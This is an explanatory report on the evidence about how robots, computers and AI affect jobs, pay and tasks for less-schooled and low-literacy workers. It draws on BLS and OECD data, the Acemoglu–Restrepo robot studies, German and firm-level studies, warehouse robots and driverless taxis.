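# How AI affects employment for workers with little schooling or low literacy: the evidence

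## Who the workers are and how the effects of technology on them are measured

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI), like the robots and computers that came before it, to do or speed up work that people used to do. Labour economists do most of the research on how this affects people with little schooling or weak reading skills, and they describe several effects. Machines can replace manual work, and software can take over clerical and service tasks such as answering customers' calls. AI can also help people do work that was once too difficult for them, which may raise their pay or may only increase competition for that work. When a technology removes jobs that used to lead out of low pay, it also hurts lower-paid workers who had not yet reached those jobs. Governments respond mostly with retraining, and much of the debate concerns people who will not move into knowledge work, which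 mainly involves handling information and is usually done in an office by people with degrees. The evidence on each of these effects depends on which workers researchers count and whom they compare them with.

### Less-schooled workers and their jobs

Less-schooled workers are people whose highest qualification is a high-school diploma or less. Workers without a degree are a much wider group that includes everyone without a four-year college degree, even those who spent a year or two at college or hold a two-year associate degree. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics can count both groups because since 1992 its main household survey has recorded the highest diploma or degree a person holds. Its schooling figures usually cover people aged 25 and over, most of whom have finished their education.

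In census data for 2022 and 2023, 29.9% of American workers had a high-school diploma or less, and 58.0% had no four-year degree. About half of the wider group, then, had been to college. The table, which adds up Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for particular occupations, shows how differently the two definitions behave from job to job. (The census survey merges some related jobs, so all cooks share one figure, as do all truck drivers.)

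| Occupation (US workers aged 25 and over) | High-school diploma or less | No four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | 78.5% | 94.7% |
| Farmworkers | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 74.2% | 93.4% |
| Construction labourers | 73.8% | 92.8% |
| Forklift and similar operators | 72.3% | 96.1% |
| Cooks | 69.4% | 93.0% |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | 62.9% | 91.2% |
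| Truck drivers | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Cashiers | 55.8% | 86.4% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| General office clerks | 33.4% | 76.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 71.7% |
| **All occupations** | **29.9%** | **58.0%** |

Less-schooled workers are concentrated in kitchens, cleaning, farming, construction and warehouses rather than in clerical work. Customer service representatives, for example, are only slightly more likely than the average American worker to have stopped at high school, though nearly three-quarters of them lack a four-year degree. A study that finds harm to clerical workers "without a degree" may well be about people who started college and left early.

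Younger workers without a degree work in a similar mix of occupations. *Class of 2026*, an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that 26.8% of those aged 22 to 27 were in service occupations and 21.5% in farming, construction, installation and production. Office support, sales and transport each employed 11 to 12%.

The schooling that a job requires is also distinct from the schooling its workers have, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) points out. According to its figures, occupations that people typically enter with a high-school diploma had 60.7 million American jobs in 2024, at median pay of $47,150 a year, and occupations that typically require no credential had 40.2 million, at $35,660. Together they made up 59% of all jobs, about twice the share of workers who stopped at high school. When the BLS measured the requirements of individual jobs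 in 2025, the figure was higher still, with 32.5% of civilian workers in jobs with no minimum schooling and 39.3% in jobs that required a high-school diploma. Many people who have been to college therefore work in the same part of the labour market as less-schooled workers.

### What low literacy means

A survey can record schooling with one question, but measuring reading ability takes a test, and few labour-market data sets include one. The main exception is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. The latest round covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, who were interviewed and tested in literacy, numeracy and problem solving (Schleicher and Scarpetta, 2024, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations*).

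The survey scores literacy on a 500-point scale divided into levels. Level 1 runs from 176 to 225 points, Level 2 from 226 to 275, and so on up to Level 5; people who score under 176 are below Level 1. Low literacy means a score at Level 1 or below. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* (PIAAC is the programme behind the survey) describes what readers at these levels can do. A Level 1 reader can find a single piece of information in a fairly short text if the text states it in the same words as the question or in close synonyms. Some Level 1 tasks involve entering personal details on a form. Level 2 tasks may require combining two or more pieces of information, ignoring competing details or drawing a simple inference, which a Level 1 reader cannot do reliably. People below Level 1 can at best understand short, simple sentences. The OECD lists understanding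 a payslip, completing an online application and following workplace procedures among the ordinary tasks that depend on basic reading and arithmetic.

Few adults with low literacy are illiterate. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* reports that most adults with weak basic skills can tell whether a simple sentence makes sense, but they do it slowly and make more mistakes. Level 1 readers need around six seconds per sentence, against about four for the strongest readers. Readers who put more effort into decoding words have less left for working out what they mean. Slow reading also seems to matter for work. Among native-born adults with weak skills, the share outside the labour force was ten percentage points higher for struggling readers than for fluent ones.

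Schleicher and Scarpetta report that 26% of people aged 16 to 65 in the average OECD country had low literacy in 2023. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, published in July 2026, gives a higher figure, 31%, because it also counts adults who are weak only in numeracy. Of the adults in the 31%, 64% are weak in both skills, 20% only in literacy and 16% only in numeracy, so excluding the last group brings the figure back to about 26%. On the combined measure, the figure is 37% in the United States, compared with 13% in Japan and 61% in Chile.

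Adults with less schooling tend to read less well, but the link is loose. Among adults aged 25 to 64, the OECD found low literacy (below Level 2) in 61% of those who had not completed upper secondary school (roughly, high school), 30% of those who had completed it without going on to higher education, and 13% of those with a tertiary qualification. The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?*, also from July 2026, reports that about half of the adults with weak literacy or numeracy had finished upper secondary school and gone no further, about 30% had not finished it, and around a fifth had more education. The same chapter tests how well schooling predicts weak skills. Given one adult with weak skills and one without, a statistical model using only their schooling correctly identifies which is which about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding occupation,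 age, parents' education and other facts raises this only to 78%.

Language explains part of the mismatch between schooling and literacy scores. People take the test in an official or widely spoken language of the country where they live. About one in five adults with weak skills belongs to a group made up almost entirely of migrants, most of whom have a different mother tongue, and three in ten of that group have a tertiary qualification. An engineer who arrived last year can count as having low literacy and will probably work in the same warehouse as people who left school at 16, but may mainly need a course in the local language.

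Reading scores have fallen most among people with the least schooling. Between the first round of the survey (2012 to 2015 in most countries) and 2023, the OECD recorded an average drop of 19 points for adults who had not completed upper secondary school, 12 points for those who had, and 9 for the tertiary-educated. A level is 50 points wide, so the largest drop is more than a third of a level. These drops do not show that individuals became worse readers, because people who do not finish school become a smaller and probably more disadvantaged group as more people finish, and the test itself changed between rounds. Changes in the population also affect the results. On the combined measure of literacy or numeracy, the share of adults with weak skills rose significantly in 11 of 27 countries, including the United States. When the OECD held age, sex and migration background constant, seven countries,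 including Canada, England and Sweden, showed a clear improvement.

### Weak skills, employment and pay

In its July 2026 figures on work and pay, the OECD again combines literacy and numeracy, comparing adults who are weak in either with adults at Level 2 or 3 in both. Around 30% of the weaker group were outside the labour force, against 19% of the middle group, and 8% were unemployed, against 5%. Those in work earned an average of $20.50 an hour, against $25.50. The difference in unemployment is the least dependable of the three, since it was statistically significant in only 12 of 31 countries, possibly because jobs were plentiful when the interviews took place.

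The pay gap varies widely between countries. After adjustment for age, sex and migration background, it exceeds $10 an hour in Singapore and Switzerland, while no significant gap remains in South Korea and the United States. The United States also has one of the largest adjusted gaps in labour-force participation, more than 15 percentage points. One possible explanation for the American results is that many people with weak skills are not in work, and that those who are have other strengths that employers pay for. None of these comparisons adjusts for schooling, so they partly reflect the value of a diploma. Causation also runs both ways, because people out of work get less practice using their skills.

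Employed adults with weak skills work in a wide range of jobs. The OECD found that only 16% of them do elementary work such as cleaning or labouring, while another 60% are in semi-skilled jobs, half of them blue-collar and half white-collar. Their pay tends to be low, with 31% in the bottom fifth of their country's wage distribution and 9% in the top fifth. Only 27% took part in any adult learning in the year before the survey, compared with 50% of other adults.

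### How a technology changes a job

Economists usually analyze these effects with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. It treats a job as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. The following example uses a supermarket checkout and invented numbers.

Suppose a store uses 400 hours of cashier work a week. Scanning goods and taking payment fill 60% of those hours, and the rest goes to bagging, refunds, questions and checking alcohol buyers' ages. The store installs self-checkout machines that take over all the scanning and payment. It now needs 160 hours for the same number of shoppers. The loss of 240 hours is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for workers when a machine takes over tasks they did.

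Checkout has also become cheaper. If the store cuts its prices, or if shorter queues attract shoppers, trade grows, and so does the work that people still do. A 10% increase in trade would raise that work from 160 hours to 176. Some of the extra demand arises outside the store, as shoppers who save on groceries may spend the money at a café and create a job there.

Then there are tasks that did not exist before. Someone has to restart a frozen machine, keep an eye out for theft and collect the goods for online orders. If this takes 100 hours, the store ends up with 276 hours of work, down from 400. With H for the original hours, s for the share of them that machines take over, g for the growth in trade and N for the hours of new tasks:

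hours afterwards = H × (1 − s) × (1 + g) + N

If machines take over a share s of the work and no new tasks appear, sales must grow by s/(1 − s) to keep total hours of work the same. When the share is 60%, sales must grow by 150%, and faster checkouts won't bring any supermarket that much growth. When it is 10%, growth of about 11% is enough. Employment can therefore hold steady or even rise when a technology removes a small part of a job, but when it removes most of the job, workers depend on new tasks or other employers.

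The total does not show who does the new work. A store could keep the same total hours even if its weakest readers lost theirs. In an earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Minimum formal education*, 83.1% of cashiers had jobs with no schooling requirement. A Level 1 reader could probably collect an online order from a list on a handheld screen, since each step means finding one item, but probably could not work through a page of instructions for a jammed machine.

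### From exposure to effect

To find out what the machines did in practice, it is not enough to watch one store over time. Suppose that cashier hours at stores with self-checkout fell from 400 to 300 a week over two years. Online shopping may have grown in the meantime, or wages may have risen, and either could account for some of the fall. Economists therefore look at similar stores without the machines. If hours there fell from 400 to 370, the estimated effect is:

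(300 − 400) − (370 − 400) = −70 hours

This method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change over time in an affected group and subtracts the change in a less affected one. It assumes that without the machines both sets of stores would have followed the same trend, which nobody can verify directly. Checking whether they moved together in earlier years helps, but a chain may have put its machines in the stores where it expected trouble finding staff. If shoppers leave the comparison stores for the faster checkouts, those stores also lose staff hours because of the machines, and the estimate understates the effect.

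Difference-in-differences also measures only how one group fared relative to another. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affects both equally, including jobs that cheaper groceries create across the whole economy. The method therefore detects displacement better than it detects the wider demand that might offset it. If nearly every employer adopts a technology at once, researchers run out of unaffected workers to compare with.

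Studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, often report only AI exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically judge this share from descriptions of the tasks. Exposure is at best a rough guide to s in the checkout sum. It doesn't measure g or N, and it doesn't distinguish tasks that AI takes away from a worker from tasks that AI makes easier.

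The Economic Policy Institute offers a simple test of whether exposure to AI predicts harm. On a scale where zero is the average occupation, American graduates aged 22 to 27 had a mean exposure of 1.00, and people of the same age without a degree had −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years, so anyone who had used exposure scores to forecast that graduates would fare worse would have been wrong. The institute concludes that AI is probably not what weakened the job market. This is a crude difference-in-differences, and the two groups might not have fared equally without AI. Hiring slowed across the economy in those years, and if a slowdown normally hits workers without a degree harder, equal rises in unemployment could conceal some extra damage to graduates.

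Nearly all of this research groups workers by schooling, often only by whether they have a four-year degree, so its implications for people with low literacy usually have to be inferred. The inference is weak because most workers in these groups probably don't have low literacy. If American workers read like the average OECD adult with the same schooling, which is only loosely true, roughly 38% of less-schooled workers and 31% of workers without a degree have low literacy. Suppose a study found that self-checkout reduced the average hours of workers without a degree by 5%. That result would be consistent with the low-literacy workers among them losing 10% of their hours, or none.

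## What robots and computers did to jobs, pay and tasks before generative AI

Computers spread through American workplaces in the 1980s and industrial robots in the 1990s, so economists can measure what happened to workers instead of inferring it from exposure scores. Both technologies mainly took over repetitive work in factories and offices, much of which paid mid-range wages to people without degrees. Economists still disagree about whether total employment fell. The answer varies by country and by whether a study follows a firm, a region or a whole economy.

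### Routine jobs and the middle of the pay scale

Before machine learning, a programmer had to spell out every step a computer was to take, so computers were best at tasks that already followed fixed rules. Routine task intensity is a score for how far a job consists of such tasks. David Autor and David Dorn set out a widely used version in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), starting from official ratings of what each American occupation involves:

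routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Here "manual" means only physical work in which a person has to keep adjusting to the surroundings, such as driving in traffic. "Abstract" covers solving problems and managing people. Because the formula uses logarithms, the score depends on the ratios between the ratings. With invented ratings, a payroll clerk rated 8 for routine, 1 for manual and 3 for abstract tasks scores ln(8/(1 × 3)), or about 1.0. A cleaner rated 2, 5 and 1 scores about −0.9, and a manager rated 2, 1 and 8 scores about −1.4. Assembly-line work is physical but highly repetitive, so its score is closer to the clerk's than to the cleaner's.

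Low-paid and highly paid jobs thus tend to have low scores, while many middle-paid jobs have high ones. As computers took over routine tasks, employment shifted towards the two ends of the pay scale, a pattern economists call polarisation. Autor and Dorn found that computers spread faster in American areas with many routine jobs, and that workers there who had not been to college moved into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and personal care. Those jobs require little schooling or reading, but most pay badly.

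The score measures how vulnerable jobs are to machines that follow rules, and by that measure truck drivers are fairly safe. Driverless vehicles and the newer warehouse robots rely on machine learning, so a low score is weaker evidence that a job is safe from them.

### Industrial robots in American local labour markets

The industry defines an industrial robot as a machine that works without an operator and that a factory can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, painting, assembly or packing. The United States had about 0.4 of these robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 by the late 2000s. The car industry was the largest user. The best-known study of their effect on employment, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work.

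No data set recorded how many robots each area had. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated an area's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose car makers added 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. An area with 10% of its jobs in car making would have an exposure of 5, and an area with 1% would have 0.5. (The full measure also subtracts the robots an industry would have added by growing.) Comparing areas by exposure is a version of difference-in-differences in which the technology affected some areas more strongly than others.

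American robot purchases are a poor measure of how robots affected jobs, because companies may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs directly. A car maker might automate because its union had won higher wages, for example, or hold back because of a local recession. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead predicted exposure from the robots that the same industries installed in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all ahead of the United States in robotics. They combined these figures with each area's mix of industries in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived. Local events in America, such as a wage dispute in Michigan, cannot explain why Swedish car plants automated. The results could still be misleading if something else, most obviously Chinese competition, affected the same industries on both continents.

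The evidence against that explanation is fairly good. Between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages in the areas that later had high exposure moved much as they did elsewhere. Within manufacturing, the industries that adopted the most robots tended to face less growth in Chinese imports, and their output grew while their employment shrank, which falling demand would not explain. Controlling for imports and the share of routine jobs barely changed the results. The car industry complicates this, because it accounts for 67% of the variation in exposure between areas. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated car-industry robots from other robots, they found similar effects for both, though the estimate for other robots was less precise.

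They estimate how robots affect an area that gains them relative to areas that do not, and how they affect the country as a whole. The table shows both sets of estimates for one additional robot per thousand workers, roughly the US increase between 1993 and 2007.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Affected area, relative to others | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
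| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| People in work, per million working-age adults | about 3,900 fewer | about 2,000 fewer |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |

The 2,000 in the third row is 0.2% of a million. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 per thousand people, so there are some 600 robots for every million adults. Dividing 2,000 by 600 gives the 3.3 jobs per robot in the last row. For someone earning $47,150, the median in jobs that people typically enter with a high-school diploma, a 0.42% wage loss is about $200 a year.

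The national losses are smaller because robots in one area make goods cheaper everywhere and raise shareholders' incomes. Comparing areas cannot detect these gains, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated them with an economic model. Its assumptions include that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by about 30% and that one robot does the work of three people. Varying the assumptions did not change the results much, but they advise more caution with the national figures than with the local ones. The national estimate implies about 400,000 fewer jobs by 2007, a modest number for an economy the size of the United States. By the same local measure, the growth of Chinese imports did about two and a half times as much damage.

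Factory jobs made up only about a third of the local losses. When a plant cuts its wage bill, its workers spend less, so jobs also disappear in construction, shops and personal services. Those industries employ many less-schooled workers who never worked near a robot. About three-quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force, and claims for disability and retirement benefits rose. Relatively few people moved away.

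Machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials lost the most. Men's employment fell by more than women's. Employment and wages fell at every level of schooling up to a bachelor's degree, but the losses reached much further up the pay scale among people with less education. Acemoglu and Restrepo found significant wage losses for all but the best-paid 15% of workers without a degree, while losses among graduates were concentrated in the lowest-paid 15%.

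Areas whose industries invested heavily in computers, or in machinery generally, did no worse in employment and wages than other areas, and on some measures did better. This is consistent with the history of routine jobs if computers mostly changed which jobs people did, while robots in these decades also reduced the number of jobs in the places that used them.

When the study period is extended to cover 1990 to 2014, the estimated local effect on employment is about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that as wages kept falling in affected areas, employers may have rehired some people. If so, part of the harm shifted from people who had lost their jobs to people who had kept them, through lower pay.

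Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, used data on the same kind of areas. They argue that the effect on employment turns positive once an area's industries have enough robots, because productivity gains eventually outweigh displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results are weakly consistent with this. When they dropped the ten most exposed areas, seven of them in Michigan, the estimated loss per robot grew, as one would expect if heavily automated areas lose less per robot. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and the country has so few heavily automated areas that any estimate of a turning point probably depends on a handful of car-making areas.

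### From lost tasks to lost pay

Robots are only one kind of automation. Software, automatic checkouts and computer-controlled machine tools also take over tasks, and no survey counts all of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work on wages uses an indirect measure, which relies on the fact that a machine that takes over tasks tends to reduce the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in the supplement to *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, define the task displacement of a group of workers as:

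task displacement of group g = Σᵢ ωᵢ(g) × [rᵢ(g) / rᵢ] × dᵢ

The sum is over industries i. The first term, ωᵢ(g), is the share of the group's wages earned in industry i. The bracketed term measures how much the group specialises in routine jobs in that industry, relative to the average for the industry's workers. The last term, dᵢ, is the percentage fall in the industry's labour share, or only the part of that fall that automation accounts for.

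For example, suppose men without a high-school diploma earn 40% of their wages in car making and the rest in restaurants, which do not automate. In car making, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 48%, a 20% drop, and these men are 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average car worker. The group's task displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20%, or 12%. Engineers who also earn 40% of their wages in car making, but have only a quarter of the average concentration in routine jobs, have a task displacement of 2%. The measure can therefore distinguish between groups of workers in the same factory, which a count of the industry's robots cannot.

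In the main paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by schooling, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and compared their pay from 1980 to 2016. Relative wage declines among groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries accounted for between 50% and 70% of the changes in the wage structure. They estimate that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8% and those of women without one by 2.3%. These estimates cover only the least-schooled workers, not those who finished high school and went no further. Much of the difference between the sexes probably arose because men were more likely to work in factories.

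The labour share can also fall for reasons unrelated to machines. A company that faces less competition can raise its prices and keep the extra income as profit, and the decline of unions can have a similar effect. Offshoring also removes routine tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found the relationship between task displacement and wages after controlling for market power and union decline, and also when they used only the part of the labour-share decline driven by automation. Automation is therefore a likely cause of a large part of the change, but the exact wage figures also depend on a model of how displaced workers compete with others for the remaining tasks.

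The same framework explains why wages can fall even though automation makes the economy more productive. The loss to workers depends on how many tasks machines take over, while the gain depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. If a machine costs almost as much as the worker, the worker loses the task but customers save very little, so little new demand creates work elsewhere. If the savings are large, employment and wages can rise. New tasks also matter, and Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, treat them as central, alongside automation, to explaining recent decades. Less-schooled workers who lose routine tasks benefit from new ones only if they can do them.

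### Why Germany looks different

Germany uses far more robots per worker than the United States. Its car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the American method to German counties, using social-security records to follow individual workers from job to job. They found no fall in total employment. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, by about half as much as in the United States, but new service jobs in the same areas made up for the loss, mostly in services that businesses buy from one another.

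The records also show that workers already in a plant when the robots came tended to stay there longer than they otherwise would have, often because they moved to different tasks for the same employer. Their new jobs paid better and involved less routine work. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who started their careers in services instead of manufacturing. More of them also chose university over vocational training.

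Average earnings of manufacturing workers hardly changed, but workers who had started out in similar positions fared differently. Those whose plants kept them earned more, while those who had to leave their plant or industry lost substantial earnings and did not easily recover. Dauth and colleagues found little difference between workers with and without higher education, and concluded that the outcome depended on whether a worker stayed with the original employer.

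The German evidence is more hopeful than the American evidence, but it does not show what happens to people with low literacy. In Germany, many people without higher education have completed a demanding apprenticeship. A plant that moves its workers to less routine tasks may find it harder to place someone who cannot follow written instructions. New service jobs offset the number of factory jobs lost, but the study does not show that the same kinds of people could do them.

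Institutions probably account for part of the contrast. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement in Germany was concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which fits the idea that organised workers push employers to retrain staff instead of dismissing them. This doesn't prove that unions made the difference, because areas with strong unions may differ in other ways. Even where new jobs make up for the lost ones, displaced workers can spend time unemployed or in jobs that do not suit them. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, note that most economic models leave out this period because they compare the position before a technology arrives with the position after everyone has adjusted.

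Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in several rich countries. They found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total employment, but did reduce the employment of low-skilled workers.

### Firms that grow and competitors that shrink

Results from studies of individual companies look even more favourable. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers for 27 years and found that robot adopters raised output by 20 to 25% within four years and employed about 10% more people. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo reported that French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 also expanded their workforces.

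Companies that bought robots might have grown anyway, since better-run companies are more likely to buy them. The Spanish study adjusted for this as far as its data allowed. A more basic problem is that a company with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. Both studies found that firms without robots lost jobs, and in France these losses were large enough that more robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

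Suppose an industry has ten factories with 100 workers each, and two of them buy robots. The two win orders and grow by 10%, from 200 workers to 220. The other eight lose orders and shrink by 5%, from 800 workers to 760. The industry now employs 980 people, 20 fewer than before. A study that compares the two kinds of factory, however, will estimate:

10% − (−5%) = +15 percentage points

As in the self-checkout example, the technology also caused the losses in the comparison group, so subtracting those losses makes its effect look better than it was. A regional study avoids part of this error because it counts workers at both kinds of factory in the same area. It still leaves out workers at rival factories elsewhere, including some in lower-wage exporting countries.

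A growing firm also doesn't necessarily offer more work to less-schooled people. In France, the share of production workers fell at companies that bought robots. If production workers made up 70% of the original 200 workers in the example and 60% of the later 220, their number would fall from 140 to 132 even at the factories that were hiring. The firm-level results are good evidence that robots can help a company compete, but much weaker evidence that they help the people who used to do its manual work.

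### How low-qualified workers' tasks changed

The Survey of Adult Skills asks workers how often they do tasks such as reading, writing, calculating and using a computer at work, which employment figures do not record. The OECD's *How has skills use changed over time* (2026) compares answers from the survey's first round, mostly in 2011 and 2012, with those from 2023 in 27 countries and economies. The low-qualified workers in its analysis have at most lower secondary education, meaning they did not complete the equivalent of high school. They are a narrower group than less-schooled workers.

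These workers reported using nearly every skill more in 2023 than a decade earlier, and their increases were mostly larger than those of better-qualified workers. Computer use and arithmetic rose most, and reading rose less. In 2012, workers typically reported never using digital tools to communicate at work in a set of occupations where over a third of workers were low-qualified. By 2023, workers in nearly all these occupations typically used email, internet calls or similar tools at least once a week, and street traders and similar sales workers used them almost every day. Farm, forestry and fishery labourers went from almost never using documents and spreadsheets to using them at least once a month.

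An OECD analysis found that most of this increase came from changes within occupations, and very little from low-qualified workers moving into more demanding ones. Someone could keep the same job title for ten years and start using a computer at work during that time.

Physical work declined too, but the OECD reports this by occupation and not for low-qualified workers as a group. The use of physical skills, especially dexterity, fell most in highly skilled occupations. Clerks reported a large decline in work that requires dexterity, while craft workers such as plumbers and carpenters reported almost no decline. These figures suggest that manual jobs gained computer tasks without losing much of their physical work.

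Part of the rise in computer use may reflect changes in the survey, because the OECD reworded some questions between rounds, including those on computer use. The comparison also covers only people in work. If employers dismissed or stopped hiring people who struggled with new software, average computer use would rise even if no individual worker used computers more. The rise is large and consistent across occupations, so neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

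The change is unfavourable for workers with low literacy, since reading scores fell most among the least-schooled adults over roughly the same period. How unfavourable it is depends on how difficult the new tasks are, but the survey's measures of skills use mainly record how often people do something. A Level 1 reader can probably handle a short message saying which shelf to restock, even if one arrives every few minutes. The same person may be unable to work with a monthly spreadsheet or follow a written change to a safety procedure, though either task adds far less to the frequency score.

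## AI in manual work: warehouses, vehicles and management by software

Unlike earlier industrial robots, machines that use machine learning can react to what their cameras and other sensors detect. This lets them do some work in less predictable surroundings, such as picking assorted goods and driving in traffic. Less-schooled workers hold most American jobs in truck driving and freight moving. Some employers leave the physical work to people and use software to direct them. Researchers have so far found clearer effects on injuries, pay and the pace of work than on the number of jobs.

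### Warehouse robots

In a typical robotic warehouse, a low, wheeled robot carries a whole shelving unit to a worker, who takes out the item a customer has ordered. The worker no longer walks the aisles but picks items much more often, usually while standing in one place. Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company says its robots relieve workers of high-risk tasks such as carrying heavy loads and handling goods at height.

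Injury records partly support this. An April 2025 study in the labour-relations journal *ILR Review*, as described by 凤凰网, found that severe injuries were 40% less common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77% more common. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, had earlier found a higher overall injury rate in the robotic warehouses, using figures Amazon filed with the government for 2017 to 2020.

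Both findings can be true. If a traditional warehouse had six severe and six minor injuries a year for every 100 workers, the study's percentages would imply 3.6 severe and 10.6 minor injuries at a robotic one. The robotic warehouse would have more injuries in total, 14.2 compared with 12, but fewer severe ones. The two kinds of warehouse may also differ in age and in the goods they handle, so robots may not account for the whole difference in injuries.

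There is little sign yet that robots have shrunk Amazon's workforce. The company planned to hire more than 300,000 seasonal workers for the 2026 holidays, 20% more than the year before (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). Other retailers were cutting back at the time. The French and Spanish factories that bought robots also grew while their competitors shrank, so Amazon's hiring is weak evidence about warehouse and shop work as a whole. A company can also hire more seasonal workers each winter while creating fewer permanent jobs.

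In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents in which the robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives hoped to keep the American workforce flat until 2033 while selling twice as many products, which would mean over 600,000 fewer hires than the company would otherwise need. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Meeting these goals would not require layoffs, but it would leave fewer openings for people looking for their first warehouse job.

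Such plans can fail. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms (Greenawalt 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). According to a February 2026 update to that page, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but is keeping the underlying technology.

Most warehouse robots do one job in a space designed around them. Developers of general-purpose robots, many of them roughly human-shaped, want machines that can work in ordinary buildings and switch between tasks. In November 2025, two American developers published results from commercial sites. Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia. Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, or roughly 72 an hour. So these robots could do simple, repetitive handling for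 long periods a year ago, and newer ones may do more. Neither result shows a robot switching between tasks such as unloading a lorry and mopping up a spill, as a new warehouse employee might on the first day.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have spread much further than general-purpose robots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was carrying passengers in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Fleets range from more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles to only dozens in Denver and San Antonio, according to Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that the world's fleet of driverless taxis more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities.

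Waymo competes with human drivers on a noticeable scale in the cities where it has operated longest. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, reports an estimate by the data company YipitData that robotaxis took 15% of spending on rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. In a survey by USC Schaeffer, a research centre at the University of Southern California, 5% of Los Angeles County residents had taken a driverless taxi in the past year and 28% had taken a ride with a human driver. The share of residents who use robotaxis may be lower than the share of spending because Waymo serves only part of the county and a small number of frequent passengers can account for a lot of spending.

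Waymo's growth in California has been uneven. It completed 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, but its third-quarter total was 3% lower than its second-quarter total. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which analyses the state regulator's data, links the summer decline to a pause in motorway driving.

The best available figures on ride-hailing drivers' earnings come from Gridwise, a company that tracks them. In the last quarter of 2025, drivers' trips per hour fell 5.3% from a year earlier in five robotaxi cities and 2.6% nationally. The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives these results, along with changes in hourly pay for several cities. A later Gridwise report, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers the fees that platforms such as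 Uber and Lyft keep from each fare.

| Area | Drivers' hourly gross pay, year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Platform's share of the fare, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| San Francisco | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Phoenix | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| United States | +1.8% | +6.9% (outside the five robotaxi cities) |

Drivers' hourly pay fell 3.7% in Los Angeles and rose 1.8% in the comparison group, a relative loss of 5.5 percentage points by a crude difference-in-differences. For a driver grossing $25 an hour, that is about $1.40 an hour before fuel and other costs. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports from Gridwise data that drivers there have also worked less overall since Waymo arrived.

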